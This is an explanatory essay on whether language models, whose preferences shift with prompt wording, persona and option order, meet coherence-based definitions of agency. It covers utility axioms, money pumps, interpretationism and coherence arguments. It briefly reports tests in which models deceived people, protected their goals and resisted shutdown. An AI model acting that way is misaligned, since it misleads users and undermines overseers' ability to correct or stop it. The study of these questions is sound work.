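# Prompt-dependent preferences and definitions of agency that require coherence

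## What coherence-based definitions of agency require, and how prompts come in

Decision theorists and economists describe an agent by its preferences. Coherence-based definitions of agency count a system as an agent only if its choices, or its beliefs and desires, are coherent to some stated degree. Choices are coherent if one utility function can represent them. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and it represents a system's choices if the system picks the option with the highest expected number.

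Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fit these definitions badly because their choices can change with the wording of the question, the character they are playing, or what came earlier in the conversation. Yet the same models plan and carry out long tasks, which is the sort of thing agents do.

Suppose a user asks a model whether it would rather write a sonnet or correct a spreadsheet, and the model picks the sonnet. The user starts a new conversation with an instruction to answer as a brisk accountant who has no time for poetry, and the model picks the spreadsheet. The user then removes that instruction and asks the original question with the spreadsheet listed first. The model again picks the spreadsheet instead of the sonnet.

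The case is invented, but its set-up is common. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* uses five wordings of a question that the AI company Anthropic had used, which asks the model which of two tasks it would rather complete. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two openly available models choose which of two tasks to complete, and used the choices to fit a score to each task. They randomised the order of the tasks so that a tendency to pick the first or second option would not be mistaken for a preference between tasks. The scores under a prompted "evil" character correlated slightly negatively (−0.146) with those under the default character.

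### Preferences, axioms and the representation theorem

A preference compares two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take it to be a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, which explains the choice. On the "revealed preference" reading, popular among economists, a preference merely represents the choice or the disposition to choose. This reading is convenient for experiments on language models, since researchers can record a model's choices whether or not it judges anything.

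Write A ≽ B for "the chooser finds A at least as good as B". A lottery is an option that yields one outcome with some probability and another outcome otherwise. The classical theory has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. If both hold, the chooser is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between B for sure and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
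- Independence: for any third option C and any probability p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when a lottery of A with probability p (otherwise C) is at least as good as a lottery of B with probability p (otherwise C).

On the choice reading, forcing a language model to choose doesn't quite guarantee completeness, because the model can always write something that isn't an answer. When Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to reply with A or B, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other replies.

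Continuity lets preferences yield distances between options as well as a ranking. Suppose the model ranks a third task, translating a recipe, between the sonnet and the spreadsheet. If it is indifferent between the recipe for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of the sonnet and a 1/4 chance of the spreadsheet, then the recipe gets 3/4 on a scale where the sonnet is 1 and the spreadsheet is 0. Independence lets us use these numbers to compare other lotteries. It requires that a model that prefers the sonnet to the recipe also prefer a coin toss between sonnet and spreadsheet to a coin toss between recipe and spreadsheet, because both tosses give the same chance of the spreadsheet.

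In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem connecting the axioms to utility. If a set of lotteries includes lotteries over lotteries, a chooser's preferences over the set satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the chooser ranks every lottery by its expected utility, the sum of p·u over the possible outcomes. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, so 5, 4 and 1 would serve for the three tasks as well as 1, 3/4 and 0. No such function can represent a cycle. If a model strictly prefers sonnet to recipe, recipe to spreadsheet and spreadsheet to sonnet, u(sonnet) would have to be greater than itself.

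Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show that anyone's preferences satisfy its axioms, and many people's do not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for sure to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Within each choice, both options share a 66% chance of the same outcome, which is $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, so this pair of preferences violates independence, but many theorists see nothing irrational in it.

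The existence of a utility function doesn't show that a system stores or consults one. A printed list that ranks every lottery by expected value satisfies all four axioms, but it isn't considered an agent. The utility function can also be a bad one. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies related theorems to language models, notes that the choices of a model that passes fit some prior probabilities and some utility function, but "both could be terrible". The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also covers only lotteries with stated probabilities, which real tasks seldom provide. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem removes the need for stated probabilities by adding axioms that imply a probability function as well as a utility function.

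For language models, the more serious limit is that the theorem covers a single preference relation and gives no rule for deciding which choices belong to it. If a model strictly prefers the sonnet by default and the spreadsheet when prompted as an accountant, no utility function can represent both preferences in one relation, but a separate function for each prompt can. The model may instead be indifferent between the tasks, which testers can check by making one task slightly more attractive. An indifferent model should then choose the improved task every time, whichever one it is.

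### From a context to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text before it when it produces its next output, including its own earlier answers. From the context the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context, and repeats the calculation. If the token for "sonnet" scores 1 higher than the token for "spreadsheet", and no other token has any probability, the software draws "sonnet" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at temperature 0.1.

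The same arithmetic explains the reversal by order. Buchanan and Foster treat position as a bonus added to a label's score, whatever the label stands for. If the sonnet is worth 0.5 more than the spreadsheet and first place adds 1.5, the sonnet leads by 2.0 when listed first and gets 88% of the draws. When listed second, it trails by 1.0 and gets 27%. Averaging its lead over the two orders, as they do, removes the bonus and leaves the 0.5. The preference reverses only because the bonus exceeds the difference in worth, so order should matter most between options that the model rates nearly alike. Buchanan and Foster find that the model's preferences are unstable only near indifference.

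The persona works through the context too. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are identical in all three conversations, but the line about the accountant changes the text from which the model computes the scores. A model first learns to continue text by all sorts of writers, so it can produce an accountant's lines as readily as a poet's. Further training then makes a helpful assistant the default character. A persona here is a character with its own traits and preferences that a model produces by default or when prompted. A very simple instruction can create one, and Gilg and colleagues shifted choices with lines such as "you adore cheese".

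### How much coherence a definition can demand

In decision theory, the axioms are norms for an agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "agent" for an entity capable of deliberation and action, so someone with circular preferences is still an agent, but one who violates a norm. A coherence-based definition makes coherence a condition of being an agent, so which entities count as agents depends heavily on how much coherence it requires.

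The strictest coherence-based definitions of agency require one utility function to represent everything a system chooses. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* uses diagnosis problems to test models against a standard of this kind, whether they are "rational utility maximizers with coherent beliefs and stable preferences". In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein argues that no pure language model can meet it. He holds that anything that works by predicting the next word is guaranteed to have intransitive preferences when someone prompts it to choose between actions. It is therefore open to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it with what it started with and less money. Goldstein presents this as an in-principle limit on the agency of such models. Awkwardly, the strict requirement also excludes everyone who chooses as Allais's subjects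 do.

A looser requirement is that some utility function fit the choices well. Yamin, Tang and colleagues take a similar approach in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then fit the cost function that best rationalises what it decided. Some function will always fit best, so such a definition needs a threshold for how good the fit must be, and it is not obvious where to set it.

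Averaging across prompts can also hide how much a model's preferences depend on wording. If a model picks the sonnet every time under six of ten wordings of the sonnet question and never under the other four, a function fitted to the averaged choices will show a mild 60% preference for the sonnet, even though the model's choice is consistent under each wording. Daniel Paleka, quoted in Nottingham's *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, distinguishes strong preferences, which persist across reasonable changes of context, wording and framing, from weak preferences, which are tendencies that appear in the average over many trials and flip under different conditions. The 60% preference in this example is weak, but a good fit to averaged data is not enough by itself to distinguish it from a strong one.

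The mildest proposal drops coherence as a condition but keeps stability as one part of agency. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree along three dimensions. "Preference rigidity" is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and ways of deciding across tasks, for instance by favouring the same kind of solution regardless of the task. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without human oversight, and goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when obstacles force it to change its approach. They do not claim that these three dimensions suffice, and they propose a way to measure each one from a model's internal activations but report no experiments. On an account like theirs, the sonnet model scores low on rigidity but may score high on the other two. Rigidity also differs from coherence, since a system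 could keep the same circular ranking across all tasks.

### Five tests under one name

A researcher who calls a model coherent or incoherent may have tested any of five things. Only some of them bear directly on whether one utility function can represent the model's choices, and a model can do well on one of the five and badly on another.

Transitivity within one format is the closest to the axioms. The tester fixes the wording, the persona and the rule for ordering the options, asks about every pair in a set, and looks for cycles. As Buchanan and Foster point out, this test is only informative across separate prompts, because the options' scores within one prompt are numbers, and the order of numbers is always transitive. Passing can also mean very little. If the tester lists the tasks alphabetically and the model always picks the first one, it will choose the recipe over the sonnet, the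 sonnet over the spreadsheet, and the recipe over the spreadsheet. These choices are perfectly transitive, but they only reflect alphabetical order.

Testing for invariance across frames exposes the alphabet model at once. A frame is a way of presenting a choice, such as its wording or order, and the tester varies it in ways meant to leave the options unchanged to see whether the answer changes. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models for both transitivity and frame invariance, with investment portfolios as the options, and found that most ranked the portfolios almost without cycles but were strongly biased by labels. On transitivity, after averaging out order effects, eleven models scored at least 0.957 out of 1, and the twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored 0.857. When each portfolio was offered against itself under the labels A and B, where an unbiased chooser splits evenly, nine of the twelve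 scored below 0.1 on the index of how evenly they split. Adding a plainly worse third portfolio shifted the odds between the original two in every model. Buchanan and Foster note that a bias between identical portfolios harms nobody, and they took single-token answers with no reasoning beforehand, so these are snap choices.

A failed invariance test needs careful interpretation. When a model answers "no" to a yes/no question about a moral dilemma, it may be favouring the verdict, the word itself or the last option listed. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, reverses each of these in balanced pairs and attributes the bias to order and wording rather than moral judgement. The size of the change to the prompt also matters. *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* reports that choices which appear stable under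 paraphrase, reordering and temperature changes shift when the same question is placed in a realistic deployment. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. Whether a deployment only frames the options or also changes them is a separate dispute.

Other studies compare stated preference, what a model says it would choose, with revealed preference, what its choices or conduct show it to favour. The sonnet model might declare a love of poetry whenever anyone asks, in any wording, and then spend a working session on the spreadsheet and leave the sonnet untouched. Its answers would be coherent but would predict its conduct poorly. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* found coherent preferences over outcomes in every model it tested, and separately tested whether those outcomes act as incentives when the prompt sets up a competition. *When Do LLM Preferences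 Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) addresses a similar question about preferences for particular entities and the behaviour that ordinary users meet. The measured gap between stated and revealed preference depends partly on the method. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared methods across 24 models and found that statements matched choices substantially better when models could answer neutrally or abstain while stating a preference.

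Coherence also requires a model to respond in an orderly way when an option improves. Suppose the user promises a hospital $10, $100 or $1,000 if the model corrects the spreadsheet, and the model chooses between each of these offers and the sonnet with no donation attached. The share of spreadsheet choices should not fall as the promised donation grows. A model may fail this test even if it always prefers the larger donation when comparing the spreadsheet offers with each other. If it then chooses the $100 spreadsheet over the sonnet, and the sonnet over the $1,000 spreadsheet, its preferences form a cycle. The research group MINT Lab ran tests of this kind and found significant incoherence. Over 20 trials at each amount, GLM-4.5 Hybrid could not order different amounts of human happiness against the life of an alligator.

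Low variance over repeated runs means that the same prompt gets the same answer each time. This is the sense furthest from coherence as defined above. With the temperature close to zero, the sonnet model will answer each of its three prompts identically a hundred times, but the three answers will conflict as much as before. Nottingham counts randomness among the reasons to describe models by their probabilities of moving from one state to the next rather than by utility functions. Randomness alone is a weak reason, because economists have long modelled human choosers as having fixed utilities plus random noise, and Buchanan and Foster prove that the formula by which a model picks its next token has exactly that form. Nottingham's stronger argument is that the probabilities themselves change with the context.

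### The problem as an argument

The difficulty fits into four lines:

1. An agent has stable preferences.
2. Language models do not have stable preferences.
3. So language models are not agents.
4. Yet language models seem to pursue goals.

For the last line, Boddy and Joseph point to the complex, multi-step tasks that systems built on these models perform, and to tests in which models deceived people, protected their goals and resisted shutdown.

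The inference to the third line is valid only if "stable" means the same thing in both premises, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both plausible. If it means that one utility function represents every choice under every prompt, language models very plausibly lack stable preferences, but few humans would then count as agents either. If it means a ranking without many cycles under a fixed prompt, it is easy to grant that agents have one, but so did most of the twelve models tested with the portfolios. The argument is strongest with a meaning between these two, perhaps preferences that are strong in Paleka's sense, and whether it succeeds then depends on measurements.

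Some philosophers and researchers accept both premises and the conclusion, and deny that appearing to pursue goals is enough evidence of agency. Those who think coherence emerges as models become more capable reply that language models do have stable preferences, or at least that more capable ones will. Another response accepts that the model is unstable but rejects the argument's unstated assumption that the model is the thing to test. The accountant and the default assistant might each be stable, in which case the agent would be the persona or the conversation. Critics of the whole approach deny that an agent needs stable preferences of this kind. The claim that models are unstable can also be challenged without appealing to more capable models. If a sonnet written as an accountant is a different option from a sonnet written as the default assistant, the model's first two answers never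 conflicted. This objection is harder to defend when the same two tasks are presented in the opposite order.

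## The view that a system with incoherent choices is not an agent

People explain what an agent does by what it believes and wants. A woman walks to the station because she wants to reach Leeds by noon and believes that the train is quickest. On this view, something without beliefs or desires may move about or produce text, but it doesn't act for reasons, so it isn't an agent. To conclude that language models aren't agents, one must also claim that a system has beliefs and desires only if its behaviour is coherent enough, and that the behaviour of language models isn't.

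### Why having beliefs and desires might take coherence

The first claim comes from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them makes good sense of what it does. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing yet about his mind, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes and desires. One of the constraints he proposes, the Rationalization Principle, requires Karl's beliefs and desires to provide good reasons for his behaviour. Of everything Karl could do at a given moment, what he does should have the highest expected utility according to the beliefs and desires ascribed to him. Those beliefs and desires must therefore be "coherent enough" to allow his options to be compared in this way.

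Lewis counts a set of beliefs and desires as Karl's even if it only "more or less conforms" to the constraints. He considers it an empirical claim that nearly every human being has such a set, though one so well confirmed that people take it for granted. He also lets beliefs and desires vary with time, so a person can want tea at eight and coffee at nine without violating the constraints. A defender of language models could likewise say that their desires change between conversations, but if the desires change whenever someone rewords the question, ascribing them explains very little.

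Donald Davidson, in *Mental Events*, argues that no single piece of behaviour reveals a belief. A man who says "yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars shows that he believes it only if he understands English, means to answer, and so on, and each added condition mentions another mental state. An interpreter therefore has to ascribe many attitudes together and look for a theory that, in Davidson's words as quoted by Lewis, "finds him consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, this principle of charity is part of what interpretation is, rather than optional.

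Davidson knew that people deceive themselves and act against their own judgement. As Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he thought a mind could contain partly separate structures of belief and desire, so that someone could accept each of two contradictory propositions while keeping them apart. But he thought a mind must still be rational on a large scale.

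Daniel Dennett requires coherence because he thinks predictions based on beliefs depend on it. He argued in 1971 that ascribing beliefs to something doesn't help an observer predict its behavior unless the observer also assumes that it believes what follows from them. Without that assumption, it could have the ascribed beliefs and still do something utterly stupid next.

Philosophers outside this tradition also require coherence. Goldstein points to Jerry Fodor, who took beliefs to be sentence-like representations in the head but required them to cause one another in ways that mostly follow the rules of logic. *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* describes the view that rationality is essential for thought as widely accepted.

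On the most radical version of interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires only if one probability function and one utility function represent all its choices. Goldstein thinks this requirement is too strong. Psychologists often use looser theories to describe people, such as prospect theory, which can accommodate the choices of Allais's subjects. But these theories still exclude cycles of preference, so a proof that language models must have such cycles would cast doubt on whether they have beliefs and desires even by the looser standard.

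### Goldstein's cycle and his Dutch book

Goldstein allows a language model to answer either by giving the most probable answer (greedy selection) or by drawing at random from its probabilities. He then makes two assumptions about a model at its best. The first, which he calls semantic coherence, is that its answers to related questions fit together, so that "yes" to "is A true?" is exactly as probable as "no" to "is A not true?". For preferences, this means that all the answers are based on one probability distribution over possible rankings. The second assumption is that the model stays uncertain which ranking is right.

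Let A be writing the sonnet, B translating the recipe and C correcting the spreadsheet. In Goldstein's example, the model gives probability .4 to the ranking A, B, C and .2 to each of three other rankings. In three separate conversations, a user asks it to choose between two tasks at a time. The probability of each answer is the total probability of the rankings that place the chosen task above the other.

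| Ranking | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | .4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | .2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | .2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | .2 | B | C | C |
| Most probable answer | | A (.6) | B (.6) | C (.6) |

A greedy model picks the sonnet over the recipe, the recipe over the spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet over the sonnet. None of the four rankings contains this cycle, which arises because a different set of rankings forms the majority for each choice. Condorcet described the same pattern in eighteenth-century elections, where majority preferences can form a cycle even though every voter has a consistent ranking.

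A trader can exploit the cycle by letting the model start with the right to do A, then offering each swap for a dollar in a new conversation. The model pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It now has what it started with and three dollars less, and the trader can begin again.

Beliefs raise a parallel problem. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one by one and that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose A and B are now two events that can't both occur, and the model is unsure which of three estimates of their chances is right:

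- With probability .4, A has a 30% chance, B 40%, and "A or B" 70%.
- With probability .3, the figures are 10%, 20% and 30%.
- With probability .3, they are 20%, 10% and 30%.

The greedy model answers 30% when asked about A, 40% when asked about B, and 30% when asked about "A or B". It gives the last answer because two of the estimates are 30% and together have probability .6. If the model trades at these prices, it will buy a bet that pays $100 on A for $30, buy one on B for $40, and sell one on "A or B" for $30. It then loses $40 whatever happens, because it collects $100 and pays out $100 if A or B happens, and no more money changes hands if neither does.

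On the usual account, a person with the same uncertainty would average the estimates, weighted by their probabilities, and arrive at 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". Those figures add up, and no bookmaker can exploit them. The greedy model instead reports its most likely estimate. Goldstein traces the incoherence to the difference between choosing the most likely answer to a question about what to do and choosing the act with the highest expected value. He concludes that language models may be too incoherent to have beliefs and desires, and suggests that people might use this incoherence to keep control of such systems.

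### Does uncertainty guarantee a cycle?

Goldstein's examples show that a cycle can occur, but he also claims that one must occur somewhere once the model spreads its probability over enough rankings. This doesn't follow. If the model keeps .4 on A, B, C but puts .2 on each of A, C, B; B, A, C; and C, B, A, the probability is as spread out as before, yet there is no cycle, since A beats B with .6, B beats C with .6, and A beats C with .8. By a standard result in voting theory, if the probability is split at random among the six possible rankings of three options, with every split equally likely, the most probable answers form a cycle only one time in sixteen. Cycles become easier to find as the number of options grows, but they are not inevitable.

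A more serious difficulty is that a model can satisfy both of Goldstein's assumptions over any number of options and never produce a cycle under greedy selection. Suppose it gives A a weight of 4, B a weight of 2 and C a weight of 1, and chooses between any two with probabilities in proportion to their weights. Then it chooses A over B with probability 2/3, B over C with probability 2/3, and A over C with probability 4/5. A single distribution over rankings generates these probabilities, and it gives each of the six rankings some probability but none more than .39. The model is very uncertain about the ranking, but its more probable answer to each comparison is always the option with the greater weight.

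The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities produces exactly this pattern whenever an option's score doesn't depend on the other options available. Goldstein mentions this kind of choice, under the name "Boltzmann rational", as a question for further work. Real models often come close to it within one format, as most of the twelve models Buchanan and Foster tested did with the investment portfolios. Whether a next-word predictor has cyclic preferences therefore depends on the probabilities it has learned, not on its architecture alone.

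Random drawing makes the problem worse. If Goldstein's greedy model draws each answer from its distribution, its three answers form a cycle in one direction or the other 28% of the time. Even the model with fixed weights gives a cycle about 18% of the time. Two rankings that differ only in the order of A and B can't produce a cycle, so Goldstein isn't quite right that two rankings with some probability are enough for one. Such rankings can still produce opposite answers to the same question, and a trader who waits for the right answers can profit from those just as well. But this sort of incoherence may just be noise around a stable preference.

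### Giving up the assumptions

Actual models often violate semantic coherence. The model that picked whichever task came first gave answers that no single distribution over rankings could produce, because they changed with the order of the list. Goldstein discusses the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on the sentence that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can't correctly answer who the first woman in space was. He treats this as a defect that an ideally rational model wouldn't have, and notes that GPT-4 showed it much less than GPT-3. His proof therefore concerns a model that lacks the kinds of failure researchers most often measure, so order effects neither refute nor support it.

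Goldstein sketches how a model could give up semantic coherence to make its answers coherent. The model would treat some questions as primary and answer them as usual, then fix its answers to the rest so that they fit. If it chose A over B and B over C, it would have to choose A over C, even if most of the rankings it treats as plausible put C above A. He leaves open whether this can work for a rich language. He also expects it to make the model worse at predicting text, since the people who wrote the text didn't settle their answers this way. That is plausible, but it matters only to developers who want accurate text prediction, and chatbot developers mostly want good answers.

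That difference matters even more for the assumption of uncertainty. Goldstein supports this assumption by arguing that training on next-word prediction penalises extreme predictions, and that text about probabilities and preferences varies as much as other text. But the models people use have also had post-training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Goldstein mentions one form of this, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sets it aside as irrelevant to his argument. It is relevant to this assumption, because rewarding a model for the best answer does not generally require the model to preserve the variety found in its training text.

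Post-training also would not have to make the model certain of one ranking. If a ranking has more than half of the probability, so does the choice it implies for each pair, and a model that always picks the more probable option will follow that ranking on every pair. If the model instead samples each answer independently, the probability must be more concentrated. With .9 on the ranking A, B, C and .1 on B, C, A, its answers to the three pairs will still form a cycle 9% of the time.

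Post-training could also make each answer more probable without making the answers consistent. If it raised the probabilities of the three answers in Goldstein's table from .6 to .99, the cycle would remain and would be easier to exploit. No single distribution over rankings could then produce the answers. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three answers in a cycle, so under one distribution their probabilities can't add up to more than 2, and here they would add up to 2.97. Concentrating probability can therefore stop Goldstein's proof from applying, by removing one assumption or the other, and still leave the cycle in place.

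The evidence on what happens in practice is indirect. *Revealed Rationality* reports findings that language models are vulnerable to Dutch books and money pumps, and describes such violations as "amenable to intervention". It also cites a 2023 comparison by Hagendorff and colleagues in which later generations of models departed less from rational choice. Generations differ in size and data as well as in post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the change.

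### People are incoherent too

If incoherence rules out having beliefs and desires, it may rule out people having them too. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of 152 students, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the first, now described as one under which 400 people would die.

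Different students answered the two versions, so the experiment didn't show any individual student choosing inconsistently. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen differently under the other description.

Another of their experiments comes close to a Dutch book. They asked 150 students to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
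- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most participants (73%) chose the sure gain with the risky loss. Only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss, although that pair leaves the chooser $10 better off in either outcome. When the researchers added up the amounts and offered the two pairs as single options, all 86 members of another group chose the better one. In a version with smaller amounts and real payments for some participants, 60% still chose the worse pair.

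Goldstein accepts that people are incoherent but denies that this supports counting language models as agents. Psychologists, he says, explain human lapses against a background of competence, as either noise or the occasional effect of a specific bias. For example, an organism that maximises expected utility 95% of the time and chooses at random otherwise is best described as more or less maximising utility. Both kinds of explanation leave the underlying beliefs and desires in place. In his view, a language model's incoherence is neither noise nor bias, because the fact that the model produces outputs according to its token probabilities already explains it completely.

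There is some evidence that models and people make different kinds of errors. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models tasks from cognitive psychology and found that the models were irrational, as people are, but in a different way. Those models are now old, and the result doesn't settle the question anyway, because a system can have both unfamiliar biases and an underlying competence.

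Goldstein's contrast between people and models is weak in its account of models. Every language model's outputs follow token probabilities, even if the model never contradicts itself, so this fact can't by itself explain why a model is incoherent. A full explanation must include why the probabilities are what they are. Sometimes that explanation is the kind Goldstein reserves for people. For instance, the earlier reversal when the tasks were reordered came from a mild preference for the sonnet plus a larger bias towards the first task listed. Similarly, if a model draws its answers at random with weights of 4, 2 and 1, its lapses result from a preference plus noise.

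A lower-level explanation of a system's behavior doesn't rule out beliefs and desires either. Lewis's interpreter starts with a complete physical description of Karl, which could presumably explain every movement he makes, and only then asks what Karl wants. Goldstein can reply that people's actions result from something like a calculation of expected value, which combines belief with desire, whereas a model's output depends only on which words are probable. He grants that a network could in principle work out utilities internally and use them to set its token probabilities, but says that its outputs would still be incoherent. The example with fixed weights shows that such outputs can be coherent, at least under greedy selection. The remaining question is what goes on inside a given model.

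The human side of the contrast is also less secure than Goldstein suggests. The second experiment fits his account, since everyone recognised the better pair once the amounts were added up, but the disease problem doesn't fit it. Tversky and Kahneman say that in such cases, comparing the two descriptions doesn't make clear which preference to give up, and they doubt whether coherence is an adequate or even feasible standard. If there is no fact about whether someone "really" prefers the sure programme, there is no underlying preference for the wording to distort.

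People and Goldstein's model still differ in whether they can discover their preference reversals. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people would like their preferences not to depend on how the options are described, and that they normally reconsider when they discover a reversal. The model can't discover one because it answers each question in a new conversation. Goldstein acknowledges that the barrier to coherence disappears when the model can see its earlier answers, and he considers whether the agent might then be the conversation. But a person whose memory was erased between questions couldn't discover reversals either, and would hardly stop having beliefs and desires as a result.

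### How much coherence is enough?

Goldstein's argument doesn't establish that language models must be incoherent, but many are, and an interpretationist still has to decide whether they are too incoherent to be agents. The texts set no numerical threshold. Lewis asks for beliefs and desires that conform "more or less", and Cavell describes Davidson's requirement as "large-scale rationality". Goldstein suggests a benchmark to measure how often models behave incoherently, and proposes that a model as coherent as people might qualify as an agent. He thinks that, for preferences, much depends on whether the rankings a model switches between largely agree.

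A human standard is appealing because any higher threshold would exclude people, the clearest cases of agents, but people's coherence varies with the question. None of Tversky and Kahneman's 86 students chose the worse pair when the amounts were added up, whereas the wording of the disease problem would apparently sway at least half of its readers. A model could therefore pass or fail depending on which questions the benchmark included. It would also look less coherent if the testers chose options that it rated nearly alike.

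There may be no exact threshold. Lewis allows that sometimes no set of beliefs and desires fits a person perfectly, and several compromises fit about equally well. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. A model that usually chooses the sonnet but chooses something else under many ordinary rewordings of the prompt may be a similar case. If so, under interpretationism there would be no definite answer to whether it wants to write the sonnet.

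## The view that coherence emerges as models become more capable

A chooser with incoherent preferences can lose money to anyone who knows how it chooses. A capable system should avoid losses it can foresee, so many people who worry about advanced AI have expected incoherence to fade as systems improve. If they are right, language models have unstable preferences because they are not yet capable enough, and later models will meet even a demanding coherence-based definition of agency.

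### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Goldstein's money pump needs a cycle among three options, but two options are enough when preferences change with wording. Suppose a chooser prefers A to B under one wording and B to A under another, and would pay $1 to satisfy either preference. If it starts with B and a trader offers A in the first wording, it pays $1 to swap. The trader then offers B in the second wording, and the chooser pays $1 to swap back. It has B again but has lost $2. Its preferences under each wording may be transitive, so a test for cycles within one wording would miss the problem.

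The size of a model's order effects indicates roughly how much a trader could take from it. In the earlier example, the sonnet was worth 0.5 more than the spreadsheet, and being listed first added 1.5 to a task's score. Suppose the model always picks the option with the higher score, and that an option's price is subtracted from its score. If the model has the spreadsheet and the trader lists the sonnet first, the sonnet leads by 2.0, so the model will pay almost 2.0 to swap. If the trader then lists the spreadsheet first, the model will pay almost 1.0 to swap back. The trader can therefore take almost 3.0 per round trip, which is twice the bonus for being listed first. The difference in worth between the tasks cancels out because it raises the price the model will pay for one swap and lowers the price it will pay for the other by the same amount.

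These are losses only if changing the wording doesn't change the options. For example, someone who buys an umbrella in the rain and pays to store it when the sun comes out hasn't wasted money.

### From avoidable losses to coherence

The argument that capable systems will be coherent has two premises. The first is that a system is liable to pursue a dominated strategy if no utility function can represent its choices. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the system cares about and worse in none. For example, a system that makes two trades and ends up with B again, having paid 2, would have done better to refuse both. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced systems will not pursue dominated strategies. It follows that they will choose as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Steve Omohundro gave an early version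 of the argument in 2007.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that we can infer nothing about behaviour from this conclusion, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches on the floor maximises a function that assigns 1 to exactly the twitches it makes in each situation and 0 to everything else.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's observation but denies that it makes coherence irrelevant, because coherence can make twitching less likely without ruling it out. She also thinks a system's coherence depends on what happens inside it. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one because they are happy there and the other because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same, but the second will probably drive off once its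 passengers settle their conflict.

Her more realistic case is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 a week by agreeing to evenings only. If the assistant only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence.

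Grace describes three ways such reasons could have an effect. A system might notice that its preferences conflict and reform them, its designers or a selection process might favour coherent systems, or coherent systems might outcompete incoherent ones. She expects a system that reforms its preferences to keep them close to the original ones. If it treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on about twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. She also expects it to pursue its aims more forcefully, because it will no longer undo its own work.

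This is an argument that there is pressure toward coherence, and Grace doesn't claim to know how strong it is. After hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, humans still make the incoherent choices that Allais described. She adds that this is uncertain evidence about AI, since designers have built computers that quickly achieved things that took evolution that long.

### Thornley's objection

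The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the premise about dominated strategies, which AI safety writers have often supported by citing "coherence theorems". He argues that no such theorems exist. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not concern losses. Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain a chooser's probabilities rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it shows that a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it applies only to choosers whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

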